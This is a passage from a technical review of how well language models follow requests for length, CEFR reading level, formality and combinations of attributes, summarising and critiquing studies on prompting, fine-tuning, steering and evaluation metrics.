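| Repeated revision, earlier attempts visible | 67.4% | 8.2 | 5.78 |
| Repeated revision, earlier attempts hidden | 32.0% | 11.6 | 4.23 |

Writing a draft first recovers the lost quality and lowers accuracy by only eight points, which suggests that choosing words and counting them at the same time hurts the text. In Xie and Lee's figures, repeated revision gives the best answers at about the same accuracy, provided the model can see its earlier attempts, although they write that their draft method beats it on quality. Revision takes about eight extra calls per answer.

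*Plan-and-Write* (2025) uses a prompt that tells the model to count words as it writes and polish the text afterwards. Polishing can change the count, so a program should check the final version.

Reasoning models can draft, count and revise before they answer. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues saw Claude 3.7 Sonnet do this, with some success on short targets and none on long ones. Their study includes six pairs of models that differ mainly in whether they reason first. Reasoning raised the score on exact requests by 0.2 to 5.9 points in four pairs, but lowered it by 4.4 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 6.6 points for DeepSeek.

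Some products also have a verbosity setting. OpenAI's API, for instance, has offered low, medium and high since GPT-5 in 2025. Users can choose a level to make answers generally shorter or longer, but they can't use the setting to request an exact number of words.

Reasoning effort, a separate setting for how much a model works through a problem before answering, does not reliably control length. When Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues raised it from low to high, the average brief grew from 1,584 to 2,321 words for Claude Sonnet 5, but only from 2,260 to 2,375 for GPT-6 Astra. Every brief from Gemini 3.8 Flash exceeded the limit at all three effort levels.

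## Requests for a reading level or a degree of formality

Language teachers often need text of a particular difficulty, and many specify it as a level on the Common European Framework of Reference for Languages (CEFR). This scale, which dates from 2001, has six levels: A1 and A2 for beginners, B1 and B2 for intermediate learners, and C1 and C2 for advanced ones. A program can check whether a text about volcanoes has 200 words by counting them, but it can't check whether the text is at level B1 that way.

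### Why a level is harder to check than a word count

The CEFR describes learners rather than texts, so to call a text B1, someone has to judge which learners could read it. According to its official summary, a learner at A1 can introduce themselves, answer questions about where they live and whom they know, and follow someone who speaks slowly and clearly. The descriptions have to fit every language, so they don't list the words or grammar of any particular one. *Alignment Drift in CEFR-prompted LLMs for Interactive Spanish Tutoring* (Almasi and Kristensen-McLachlan, 2025) notes that the official self-assessment grid has little or no grammatical content.

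Automatic classifiers usually assign a level close to the right one, but not always the exact one. *Classifying German Language Proficiency Levels Using Large Language Models* (2025) reports a model that gave every text either the correct level or one next to it. A classifier that always guessed one level too high would score just as well, so this result doesn't show that the model can tell B1 from B2. Gendron, Guibon and d'Aquin (2026), in *Conversational Control with Ontologies for Large Language Models*, trained a decision tree on text features such as readability formulas and average word length. It picked the exact level 66 percent of the time. If a classifier like that did the scoring, a language model that always wrote at the requested level would appear to succeed only about two-thirds of the time.

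Simple rules for measuring reading level also have problems. *How Natural Language Proficiency Shapes GenAI Code for Software Engineering Tasks* (2025) gives a text the level of its hardest word, so a single B2 word like "abandon" raises a whole paragraph to B2. By this rule, three language models given no instruction about level wrote 491 of 492 task descriptions at B2 or above. But longer texts tend to get higher levels under this rule, even when their vocabulary is no harder overall. If 2 percent of an author's words are B2 or harder, a 50-word text has a 64 percent chance of containing at least one, and a 200-word text has a 98 percent chance.

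People agree much better on which of two texts is harder than on which level a text belongs to. In *Controlling Language Difficulty in Dialogues with Linguistic Features*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) had three experts compare all 4,950 possible pairs of 100 lines of textbook dialogue. Each expert's score for a line was how often they judged it the harder of the two, and the experts' scores had an average correlation of 0.935. So difficulty is fairly easy to judge, at least in short dialogues, but it is hard to decide where one level ends and the next begins.

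### Prompting and fine-tuning

Malik, Mayhew and colleagues (2024) partly avoided the boundary problem in *From Tarzan to Tolkien* by predicting a text's level as a number. Control error then depends on the gap between the predicted and requested levels, so a text just over the border into B2 counts as a small error when B1 was requested, instead of a complete failure. They tested GPT-4 and two open 7-billion-parameter models, Llama 2 and Mistral, on writing stories at a requested level.

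GPT-4 matched the requested CEFR level more closely when the prompt described the levels in more detail. With prompting alone, the open models did much worse than GPT-4, but fine-tuning and reinforcement learning together made them comparable. The fine-tuning used text generated by GPT-4, so these smaller models partly learned to imitate how GPT-4 writes at each level.

Later results for small models are less encouraging. Gendron and colleagues tested seven open models with up to 8 billion parameters. They asked each model questions, requesting answers at one of the six levels, before and after fine-tuning it on sentences with a level marker at each end. Their decision tree assigned the requested level to 14 to 19 percent of answers before fine-tuning and 19 to 26 percent after. Random guessing would give 17 percent.

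Fine-tuning reduced the seven models' average error from between 1.65 and 2.42 levels to between 1.22 and 1.77. A model that wrote every answer at B1 would have an average error of 1.5 levels if requests were spread evenly over the scale. None of the models did better than that before fine-tuning, and only three did afterwards. Some of the measured error comes from the classifier, which was 66 percent accurate on news texts and whose accuracy on chat answers is unknown. But these scores provide little evidence that the models could write at a specific level.

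### Five prompts for an Arabic essay

Rabih, Qwaider and Briscoe (2026), in *Can LLMs Control Readability?*, tested how much detail about the reading level a prompt should include. They had GPT-4o write Arabic essays on 161 topics, each suited to beginner, intermediate or advanced learners. The first prompt gave only the topic. The second added a CEFR level. The third also described the syntax of that level, including how deeply its sentences nest. The fourth replaced the syntax description with a list of words suited to the level, and the fifth included both.

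To score the essays, they built a reference profile for each level from 3,428 existing essays. A profile contains the averages of more than 40 features, such as sentence length and the number of adjectives. Each feature is expressed as a distance above or below its overall mean, in standard deviations. Cosine similarity then compares a level's reference profile $P$ with the average profile $Q$ of the essays that GPT-4o wrote for it:

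$$\cos(P, Q) = \frac{\sum_i P_i Q_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i P_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i Q_i^2}}$$

The result is 1 if both profiles differ from the mean in the same direction and proportions, and −1 if they differ in opposite directions. The table shows the first three prompts. Essays written without a level were scored only in three broad bands, so neighbouring levels share a value.

| Prompt | Overall | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 | C1 | C2 |
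|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic only | 0.10 | −0.77 | −0.77 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Level | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.36 | −0.22 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Level and syntax | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.90 | −0.23 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.96 |

Asking for a level clearly works for beginners' essays. Without a level, GPT-4o's essays on beginners' topics departed from the mean in nearly the opposite direction from the A1 and A2 profiles. Naming the level corrected this, especially for A1. The request made no measurable difference for advanced essays, where GPT-4o scored 0.97 without it because it already writes complex Arabic about advanced topics.

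The essays requested at B1 were too complex and resembled B2 essays. Rabih and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o overestimates intermediate difficulty. B2 may be close to the model's default. That would be consistent with the task descriptions in English, but the hardest-word rule makes the comparison weak.

The negative scores may overstate the drift. The B1 profile lies close to the mean, so a small excess can reverse the sign of a feature. For instance, B1 reference essays average 180 words and B2 essays 233, while the mean of all six levels is 193. A set of B1 essays that averaged 207 words would be only halfway to B2 but about as far above the mean as the reference is below it.

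Cosine similarity also does not measure how far a profile is from the mean. Essays twice as far above the mean as the C1 profile on every feature would still score 1.

The syntax prompt scored best overall, but its instructions included target values from the same reference profiles later used to score the essays, an advantage much like that of the oracle control described earlier. (According to the paper's abstract, vocabulary constraints gave the best result, but its results show that the syntax prompt did.) Adding vocabulary lists instead lowered the overall similarity from 0.74, the score for naming the level alone, to 0.65, and the combined prompt scored 0.66. Rabih and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o built its sentences around the required words, which disturbed the grammar. At B1, however, the combined prompt scored 0.59, while none of the other three prompts that specified a level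 scored above zero.

It's also unclear how well these profiles represent real learners. Machine-generated essays make up 94 percent of the reference collection, and the A1 and C2 profiles contain no student essays. A high similarity score therefore mostly means that GPT-4o's essays resemble other synthetic essays. Each score compares averages over many essays, so it doesn't measure how often individual essays are at the right level.

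### Requesting linguistic features instead of a level

One way around a vague label is to request measurable properties that go with it. Thillainathan and Koller (2024), in *Fine-grained Controllable Text Generation through In-context Learning with Feedback*, did this for US school grades with GPT-4o. A small model first predicts, from the source sentence and the desired grade, four values for the rewritten sentence:

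- its number of words
- its number of difficult words
- its dependency depth, which is how many grammatical links separate the main word from the most deeply nested one
- its longest dependency, which is the greatest distance between two directly linked words

GPT-4o then rewrites the sentence to match. A program measures the result. If a value is wrong, the program reports the actual value and prompts the model to try again, up to ten times.

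On 100 test sentences, a plain request produced the exact dependency depth requested 19 percent of the time. Adding worked examples, a written analysis and feedback raised this to 81 percent, and raised the rate for matching the exact number of difficult words from 22 to 86 percent. Rewriting a given sentence was much harder than writing freely. GPT-4o hit the requested word count 30 percent of the time when rewriting and 70 percent when it could invent any sentence.

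For each school grade from 1 to 12, the researchers rewrote the test sentences, joined them into one document and checked whether the majority result of several readability formulas matched that grade. The full method succeeded for eight grades (66.7 percent), an earlier fine-tuned model for seven (58.3 percent) and a prompt that simply named the grade for three (25 percent). The full method's lead over the simple prompt is substantial, but with only twelve cases, its lead over the fine-tuned model could easily be chance.

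Xu and colleagues instead trained a model to follow the feature requests. Their data came from an app in which schoolchildren practise English dialogues. A larger model, Qwen-plus, wrote six replies for each of about 18,000 dialogue contexts, one per CEFR level. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B on such replies in two ways. One version learned from the level requested from Qwen-plus. The other learned from eleven features measured in the finished reply: four readability scores, five measures of length and sentence structure, and the shares of words on two school vocabulary lists.

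The feature labels are more informative because they describe the reply that was actually written. If Qwen-plus wrote a B1 reply when asked for A2, the first version would learn from a reply wrongly labeled A2.

To compare the versions, Xu and colleagues rescaled each feature from 0 (easy) to 1 (hard) and averaged all eleven into one difficulty index. In the table, "spread" is the standard deviation across replies to the same request.

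| CEFR level requested | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 | C1 | C2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average difficulty | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| Spread | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.19 |

| Feature value requested | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average difficulty | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Spread | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

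When requests name a CEFR level, replies to A1 and A2 requests are almost equally difficult, as are replies to B2 and C1 requests. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, an A2 reply is harder than an unrelated A1 reply only 52 percent of the time, and a C1 reply is harder than a B2 reply 55 percent of the time. When requests give feature values instead, the reply to the higher of two neighbouring requests is harder 83 to 90 percent of the time.

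The comparison somewhat favours the feature model, because the index consists of the same eleven features that its requests specify. The CEFR doesn't require an A1 text to score 0, so the wider range isn't an advantage in itself. However, the index correlated at 0.950 with the average of the experts' difficulty scores, about as closely as another expert's scores would be expected to. The smaller spread therefore probably means that readers would also find the difficulty steadier. Xu and colleagues' headline figures are better still, with a range of 0.07 to 0.88, but they come from a version with an extra round of training that the CEFR model didn't get.

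Of the requested features, the model matched length most closely. It matched the depth of the sentence structure well at low settings and poorly at high ones. But the results improved when the researchers removed length from the request. They suggest that the model had kept to the length limit even when that left the dialogue task unfinished.

Quality also dropped at the easiest setting, where 87 percent of replies were natural and completed their task, compared with 94 to 97 percent at the middle settings. One task was to say that you like drawing mountains because they look beautiful and to ask Tom about drawing at the park, which is hard to do in a few simple words.

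At the other extreme, harder text can be stilted. In one of the paper's examples, "Do you like meat?" in the easy version becomes "do you have an affinity for meat?" in the hardest, where it is introduced as "a gastronomical inquiry". The index scores the hardest version at 0.81, but an advanced learner gains little from practising it.

### How a level changes over a conversation

All of these tests score one output at a time, but a language tutor has to stay at the student's level for a whole conversation. Almasi and Kristensen-McLachlan tested this in Spanish with four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters: Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Each model played both tutor and student, with a separate chat history for each role. The tutor's system prompt named A1, B1 or C1 and included the official description of that level. The student's prompt mentioned no level,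 and the student's first message was always "Hola". They ran 30 dialogues of nine turns for each model and level, 360 in total.

On average, messages were harder to read when a higher level was requested. On one Spanish readability formula, where higher scores mean easier text, B1 messages scored 4 to 9 points lower than A1 messages, depending on the model, and C1 messages scored 12 to 17 points lower. But the scores of individual messages overlapped considerably across levels. Even the hardest averages, around 70, correspond to text for Spanish schoolchildren, so the C1 tutor may have been too easy for advanced learners. Some C1 messages from Llama and Gemma scored around 50, so these models could write harder Spanish.

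As the conversations went on, messages became harder to read at all three levels, and the gaps between the levels shrank. Tutors at every level also wrote longer messages, and the lengths converged. Almasi and Kristensen-McLachlan call this "alignment drift" and interpret it as a return to how the models write when no level is requested.

Responsiveness has to be measured at each turn, because testing only the first reply would miss this problem and averaging over the conversation would understate it. Suppose the gap between A1 and C1 falls steadily from 20 points in the first message to 4 in the ninth. The average gap is 12 points, which looks like reasonable control, but by the end the beginner and the advanced student are getting nearly the same Spanish.

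Control error alone could be misleading here. If C1 messages start out too easy and become harder, their error shrinks even while the requested level has less and less effect on difficulty.

The experiment does not show what caused the drift. With every turn, the instruction about the level makes up a smaller part of the model's context and the student's messages make up a larger part. Nothing kept those messages at A1, so the tutor may have been adapting to its student, as a good tutor should if the student really is more advanced. Almasi and Kristensen-McLachlan acknowledge this possibility but expect similar drift with human students, because other research has found that models follow system prompts less well over long conversations with real users.

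Adding a tutor with no requested level would have shown whether the others were returning to a default, and adding a student held at A1 would have shown how much of the drift comes from the student. The statistical analysis tests only the average difference between levels over whole conversations, so the evidence for drift comes from the plotted curves. These show the differences between levels narrowing for all four models, apart from a late jump in readability for Gemma at B1.

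A tutor could also change the level deliberately. In the system that Gendron and colleagues propose, the requested level is the highest that the user has shown so far, so it doesn't drop back after the classifier rates a message too high. If the classifier rates 15 percent of messages too high and its errors are independent, the chance that it does so for at least one of nine messages is 77 percent.

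The paper's sample conversation shows how far a single reply can miss its target level. The user asks "What is machine learning?", which the system classifies as A1. The model should answer at A1, but the classifier rates its reply, which mentions "a subset of artificial intelligence" and "algorithms", as C2.

### Formal and informal translation

Models do much better at choosing between formal and informal address in translation. Merx and colleagues tested this with Gemma-3-27B on CoCoA-MT, the collection of paired formal and informal translations described earlier. The test supplemented their main study of translations tailored to a purpose.

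A plain instruction to use one register or the other gave the 95.0 percent accuracy reported earlier. When the prompt described only the social situation, without naming a register, accuracy averaged 93.1 percent across the same eight languages. A model that ignored the request would score 50 percent, so the description produced 96 percent of the instruction's improvement over that baseline. The results ranged from 84.8 percent in Japanese to 97.7 percent in German.

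The 93.1 percent figure depends on only six well-chosen situations, one for each register in three kinds of conversation. The researchers substituted one of them, the professional conference, for the public forum after seeing the forum's results. Results are likely to be less consistent when users describe a more ambiguous situation.

More detail didn't always help. An instruction that described the audience and subject as well as naming the register averaged only 88.4 percent, and scored 71.1 percent in Hindi and 78.9 percent in French. The extra details may sometimes have suggested the opposite register, but the experiment didn't separate their effects.

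Gemma also used clues in the text. The next table shows the percentage of its translations that were formal when the prompt didn't specify a register, counting only translations the metric could score.

| Source text | German | Spanish | French | Hindi | Italian | Japanese | Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat about various topics | 10.6 | 2.7 | 65.8 | 68.2 | 1.4 | 36.8 | 0.0 |
| Telephone conversations | 9.9 | 6.2 | 59.7 | 51.8 | 3.9 | 26.7 | 4.3 |
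| Customer-service calls | 78.0 | 56.3 | 95.3 | 95.0 | 29.4 | 69.9 | 29.4 |

In every language, customer-service calls were the most likely to come out formal. So the model already links situations with levels of formality, and describing the situation in the prompt makes use of that link. The table also shows that requests are easier when they match the model's default. Its Dutch chats are already informal, but to produce an informal French service call it has to depart from its default nearly every time.

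### Why two options are easier than six levels

Part of the difference comes from the number of options. Xu and colleagues' model with CEFR levels makes its errors between neighbouring levels. It could barely separate A1 from A2, but by the same calculation as before, a C2 reply is harder than an A1 reply about 98 percent of the time. A user who needs only "easy" or "hard" could rely on that model about as much as a translator can rely on Gemma for formality.

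Grammar also makes formality easier to control. In German, the choice between "Sie" and "du" largely determines how formal a sentence is, and the rest of the sentence has to agree with it, so an early choice helps keep what follows consistent. Reading level, by contrast, depends on the whole text. A simple first sentence doesn't stop the second from being complicated, and each additional sentence is another chance for the text to become more difficult.

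Formal and informal address in German are also easier for a model to learn than CEFR levels, and easier to check. German training texts that address someone usually show their register in the pronoun, whereas few texts are labeled with a CEFR level. A German speaker can recognize the wrong pronoun at once, but even a good classifier may place a text one level too high or too low.

This advantage comes from the grammar of particular languages, so it doesn't apply to formality in general. Japanese has more than two degrees of politeness and expresses them in many places in a sentence, and accuracy with described situations was lowest in Japanese. English has no formal "you", so a request for a "slightly more formal" English letter is closer to a request for B2 than to a choice between "du" and "Sie". That fits GPT-4's earlier trouble with ten levels of formality.

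## Asking for several attributes at once

Users often ask for several attributes at once. A teacher, for example, might want a text about volcanoes that is short, formal and easy to read. A model that can meet each of these requests separately may still fail to meet them together, mainly because changing one attribute can change another. Making a text more formal often makes it harder to read.

### The response table

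A response table shows these effects, with a row for each request to change one attribute and a column for the measured change in each attribute. The diagonal entries are the measured changes in the requested attributes, and all other entries are side effects. The table below describes an invented model, using three attributes scored from 0 to 1. Each request is for an increase of 0.20.

| Request | Change in length | Change in formality | Change in difficulty |
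|---|---|---|---|
| Longer | +0.20 | +0.02 | +0.06 |
| More formal | +0.04 | +0.16 | +0.12 |
| Harder to read | +0.06 | +0.10 | +0.18 |

If the effects add up, we can also use the table to predict what happens when a user combines requests. Asking for more formal and harder text raises formality by 0.16 + 0.10 = 0.26 and difficulty by 0.12 + 0.18 = 0.30, both more than the requested 0.20. Asking for more formal but easier text raises formality by only 0.16 − 0.10 = 0.06 and lowers difficulty by only 0.18 − 0.12 = 0.06. The two requests mostly cancel, so the user gets 30 percent of each requested change. To get the full 0.20 for both, they would have to ask for about 0.68 more formality, 0.70 less difficulty and a little more length.

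In *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) steered the activations of Llama 2 7B toward less sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and toward more warmth, and scored both traits out of 100.

| Steering | Sycophancy | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0 | 61.5 |
| Less sycophancy | 46.0 | 26.5 |
| More warmth | 84.5 | 66.0 |
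| Both, standard method | 51.5 | 30.0 |
| Both, separate axes | 51.5 | 43.0 |

Lowering sycophancy by 39 points also lowered warmth by 35 points, but raising warmth barely changed sycophancy, so when steering one attribute affects another, the reverse doesn't necessarily hold. When both were steered together, sycophancy scored 51.5 and warmth 30.0, fairly close to the 45.5 and 31.0 predicted by adding the separate effects.

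The last row shows the researchers' remedy. Because the steering vectors for related traits point in similar directions, the method describes the activations in coordinates where each trait has its own axis, then changes one coordinate at a time. In the original coordinates, each change is still a step along that trait's original vector, so the method can only alter the sizes of the steps. It recovered 13 points of warmth but left the model 18.5 points less warm than without steering.

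### Three causes of side effects

Some attributes affect each other because of how researchers measure them. MACSum's specificity metric is

$$f_{\text{spec}} = \frac{0.1\,v + 0.2\,t + 0.3\,n + 0.4\,c}{s}$$

where $v$, $t$, $n$, $c$ and $s$ are the numbers of verbs, tokens, nouns, numerals and sentences. Ten more tokens in a one-sentence summary raise the score by at least 2 points, even if they add no facts. In the human-written meeting summaries of the test set, "normal" and "high" specificity differ by only 1.2 points. Joining two sentences with "and" roughly doubles the score, whereas adding another sentence of the same kind leaves it unchanged. A request for more length therefore raises measured specificity if the model writes longer sentences, but not if it just writes more of them.

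The Flesch–Kincaid grade creates a similar link. Chang and colleagues trained a model with reinforcement learning, and when it made one text less formal, it added so many filler phrases that the average sentence grew from 23 to 33 words. The grade rose from 9.9 to 12.6, even though the words became slightly simpler.

Other attributes are separate in principle but usually occur together in training texts. When Chang and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 70B to make texts harder to read, it also made them more formal, which their readability formulas don't require. One of their examples shows that a model can avoid this. They asked Llama 3.1 8B for a more formal but easier version of a text whose sentences averaged 22.5 words. Before training, the model used much longer words and kept the sentences at 22 words, so the text became far harder. After training, it also used longer words but cut the sentences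 to 12.5 words, which offset the difficulty the longer words added.

Finally, some combinations of requests cannot be met together. No ten-word summary can name twelve people. Test sets contain few such combinations because researchers try to keep them out. MACSum's annotators could skip combinations they found too difficult, and Chang and colleagues assume that every request in their test is feasible. Users' requests are not screened this way, and when a model meets two requests out of three without comment, the user gets no indication that the third was impossible.

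### Changing one request at a time in MACSum

Zhang and colleagues tested how much changing one attribute affects the others in their text-marker model. For each attribute, they picked 200 test samples and randomly changed its requested value, for example from "long" to "short", while keeping the other requests the same. They then generated new summaries and used the control error rate to compare them with the model's original ones on every attribute. The rate here measures change rather than error, because both summaries came from the model.

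For news, changing the requested length had the largest effect on the other attributes, while for meetings, changing extractiveness did. Changing specificity had the least effect in both. Zhang and colleagues suggest that length has large side effects in news because the model controls length so well there. This fits the model's much weaker response to length requests for meetings.

If they are right, the size of a side effect is misleading on its own. A model that ignores a marker has no side effects from it, so a fairer measure would divide each side effect by the intended change. In the invented table, a request for formality raises formality by 0.16 and difficulty by 0.12, so difficulty rises 0.75 points for every point of formality gained. The control error rate also drops the sign, so we can't tell from the experiment whether shorter summaries became more or less specific.

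Three of the paper's examples show how combined requests go wrong. In one, the request was for a short but highly specific summary about a campaign. The annotator wrote a 13-word sentence about Hillary Clinton's campaign video. The text-marker model used 15 words, and the version with both text markers and trained vectors used 19, in two sentences. Zhang and colleagues see this as a conflict between the two requests, since short summaries tend to give only the main events. But the text-marker model's two extra words are weak evidence of a conflict, and the 19-word summary scores lower for specificity on their own metric than the annotator's (about 4, compared with above 5), because the formula divides by the number of sentences.

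Another example is the summary about education described earlier, which shows what Zhang and colleagues call "topic defocus", in which the model relies on the topic word instead of focusing on the topic.

The last example asked for a meeting summary taken entirely from the wording of the transcript. The model produced a string of ungrammatical fragments. Part of the problem is the request itself, because people don't speak in sentences that make a good summary. The annotator's summary is also hard to read, with phrases like "I dunno" and "gonna".

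### Twelve conversational styles

The largest response table among these studies comes from *A Concise Agent is Less Expert* (Cho, Yuan and colleagues, 2026). It has 144 entries, one for each pairing of twelve requested styles with the same twelve measured styles. The researchers chose styles that developers often request, such as friendly, concise and expert, from a survey of 127 papers on conversational agents. They asked GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3 8B for each style in turn. A judge model then compared every response with one written without a style request and chose which showed a given style more strongly. The win rate is the share of comparisons won by the response with the style request, so 50 percent means that the request had no effect on the measured style.

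The requests generally had the intended effect, but the side effects were often large. Asking for a concise response cut the win rate for expertise to 25.6 percent and for helpfulness to 23.2 percent. Asking for expertise made responses seem more efficient (66.0 percent), but asking for efficiency made them seem less expert (35 to 38 percent; the paper gives two figures). The judge, Qwen3-8B, may account for part of these side effects, because judge models tend to favour longer texts and asking for concise or efficient responses made the responses much shorter.

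Cho and colleagues tested asking for both styles as a remedy, using five pairs in which requesting the first style had weakened the second. The table shows win rates in percent when the prompt requested only the first style, both, or only the second.

| First and second style | Model | First style: first, both, second | Second style: first, both, second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise, expert | Llama 3 | 81.2, 48.2, 47.9 | 28.1, 70.9, 70.9 |
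| Efficient, helpful | Llama 3 | 53.2, 39.4, 58.7 | 29.1, 94.5, 59.9 |
| Curious, empathetic | Llama 3 | 82.2, 93.4, 73.0 | 43.8, 87.8, 83.8 |
| Engaging, impartial | Qwen3 | 98.2, 99.0, 24.8 | 30.4, 48.4, 78.8 |
| Polite, efficient | Qwen3 | 69.7, 98.3, 22.1 | 44.0, 64.1, 52.2 |

Asking for both expertise and conciseness gave almost exactly the same result as asking for expertise alone. Cho and colleagues suggest that an expert answer needs a minimum length. Yet "curious" and "empathetic" worked better together than separately, as did "polite" and "efficient". Adding up the separate effects would not have predicted the result for "polite" and "efficient", since a request for efficiency alone made Qwen3 much less polite. Reversing the order of the two styles in the prompt did not remove the side effects.

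Adding a steering vector for the second style instead was no better. With Llama 3, it restored expertise to 66.0 percent but reduced the win rate for conciseness to 36.7 percent.

### Scoring missed targets and side effects separately

A single error figure doesn't show whether a model changed too little or changed the wrong things. Chang and colleagues therefore split the error in two. They treat each text as a point whose coordinates are its attribute values. Let $d$ be the requested change, from the source text to the target, and $m$ the change the model actually made. With $u = d/\lVert d\rVert$ as the direction of the request, the two measures are

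$$\text{miscalibration} = \frac{|u\cdot(d-m)|}{\lVert d\rVert}, \qquad \text{orthogonality} = \frac{\lVert m-(u\cdot m)\,u\rVert}{\lVert m\rVert}$$

Miscalibration is how far the model falls short of or overshoots the target in the requested direction, divided by the size of the requested change. Orthogonality is the size of the change at right angles to the requested direction, divided by the size of the whole change. When asked for "more formal", the invented model falls 0.04 short of the requested 0.20, so miscalibration is 0.20. The changes in length and difficulty combine to $\sqrt{0.04^2 + 0.12^2} = 0.126$ and the whole change is 0.204, so orthogonality is $0.126/0.204 = 0.62$.

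Chang and colleagues tested four attributes: reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. They made 2,048 requests, each naming three of the four, and told the models not to change anything else. Llama 3.3 70B had the lowest median orthogonality of the models tested, 0.718, so it typically made about as much change at right angles to the requested direction as along it. Changes in random directions would have a median of about 0.91. Larger models missed their targets by less, with median miscalibration falling from 0.667 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.455 for the 70B version, but orthogonality hardly improved. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the result may not hold for the strongest models of late 2026.

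These figures don't cleanly separate missed targets from side effects. If a user asks for equal increases in formality and length and the model increases only formality, orthogonality is 0.71, even though no other attribute changed. Since every request in the main test named three attributes, some of the 0.718 must reflect changes in the wrong proportions. Side effects can also show up as missed targets. When a user asks the invented model for a more formal but easier text, miscalibration is 0.70 and orthogonality only 0.23, although the model falls short mainly because each request has a side effect on the other attribute.

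The instruction not to change anything else may make models too cautious. When Chang and colleagues removed it and added specific editing suggestions, the median miscalibration of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.667 to 0.444. Picking the best of four attempts lowered the model's median orthogonality to 0.673, below that of any model limited to one attempt, so at least some of the side effects were avoidable.

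Their reinforcement learning experiment shows why an evaluation needs both measures. It used only reading difficulty and formality, and each request was to change just one of them, so wrong proportions were not an issue. The table gives averages for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Training reward | Miscalibration | Orthogonality |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Low total error | 0.294 | 0.160 |
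| Low miscalibration only | 0.542 | 0.366 |
| Low orthogonality only | 1.463 | 0.025 |

Returning the source text unchanged would give a miscalibration of 1, so on average the untrained model did hardly better than that. The model with the fewest side effects did considerably worse. Rewarding low total error brought the output much closer to the targets but didn't reduce orthogonality. (The paper's text reports a drop to 0.121, but according to its table that figure belongs to the best of 128 attempts by the untrained model.)

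Chang and colleagues also report that this training nearly closed the gap in orthogonality, where lower is better, between requests to move both attributes in the same direction and requests to move them in opposite directions. The gap narrowed mostly because results for same-direction requests, the easier case, got worse. Their orthogonality rose from 0.216 to 0.322, while that of opposite-direction requests fell only from 0.330 to 0.317.

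*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) measures side effects that a handful of text attributes would miss. GPT-4o-mini rates how clearly each response expresses the requested concept, from 0 to 2. The paper also subtracts the steered model's average scores for language quality, general capabilities, and safety and reliability from the unsteered model's averages on the same prompts. Repeating this at each steering strength lets developers see how much these scores drop as the effect gets stronger. But the difference between averages can be zero even if steering improves half of the responses and damages the other half. Chang and colleagues avoid that problem by measuring the distance for each output.

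### Combinations missing from the training data

A training set may not contain every combination of attributes that a user could request. In *Seen to Unseen*, Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2023) tested how models handle the missing combinations. They labelled replies in everyday dialogues with one of six emotions and one of four acts, such as informing or asking a question. They trained models on 18 of the 24 possible combinations, using 12,504 examples, and tested them on the other six. Every emotion and act in the test also occurred in training, but not in the same combinations.

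A separately trained classifier checked whether each reply had the requested emotion and act. The table shows the results in percent for CTRL, which uses markers, and for DCG, the researchers' own method. DialoGPT, the dialogue model that DCG is built on, received no request.

| Model | Emotion, seen | Emotion, unseen | Act, seen | Act, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DialoGPT | | 50.4 | | 27.8 |
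| CTRL | 71.3 | 67.3 | 43.2 | 33.5 |
| DCG | 71.1 | 70.7 | 39.1 | 39.0 |

For unseen combinations, CTRL's accuracy on acts was only 5.7 points higher than that of a model given no request. Harder test combinations probably don't explain this, because the same six combinations should then have lowered DCG's accuracy too. The results don't show how often a reply met both requests, but for CTRL on unseen combinations it was at most 33.5 percent of the time.

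DCG's training gives the model a reason not to ignore either attribute. It compares the probability of the real reply $r$ under the correct combination $c$ with its probability under a set $C'$ of wrong ones, given the dialogue so far, $x$:

$$L = -\log\frac{p(r \mid x, c)}{p(r \mid x, c) + \sum_{c' \in C'} p(r \mid x, c')}$$

If the reply is equally probable under the correct combination and three wrong ones, the fraction is 1/4 and the loss is 2 bits. If it is ten times as probable under the correct combination as under each wrong one, the loss is about 0.4 bits. Without this loss term, DCG's accuracy on emotion for unseen combinations fell to 60.4 percent.

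Zeng and colleagues also proposed a measure called Multiple Attribute Evaluation. It gives a language model the reply and the requested attribute and uses the probability of the answer "yes" as the score. These scores correlated more strongly with human ratings than the classifier's did, with Pearson correlations of 0.68 against 0.52 for emotion and 0.54 against 0.39 for act. Because the classifier's correlations are modest, small differences in the table may not be meaningful.

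How much accuracy drops depends on which combinations researchers leave out of training. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking and Improving Compositional Generalization of Multi-aspect Controllable Text Generation*, compared three ways of choosing them on four collections of reviews. The easiest leaves out one combination at a time. Another leaves out half, chosen so that the pairs of attributes in the test differ as much as possible from those in training. The hardest keeps as few combinations as possible in training while still including every attribute value. The table gives average accuracy, in percent, for seen and then unseen combinations.

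| Method | One left out | Half left out | As few as possible in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTRL | 78.9, 75.1 | 77.8, 70.0 | 77.9, 65.9 |
| DCG | 79.7, 76.7 | 78.4, 67.7 | 78.9, 59.3 |
| FUDGE | 59.4, 42.1 | 57.2, 41.5 | 58.0, 40.9 |
| PPLM | 41.1, 40.6 | 42.3, 39.6 | 43.1, 40.2 |
| Llama 2, five examples in the prompt | 62.6, 40.8 | 63.0, 42.1 | 62.8, 43.0 |
| ChatGPT, five examples in the prompt | 56.6, 49.2 | 57.1, 49.8 | 56.6, 49.5 |

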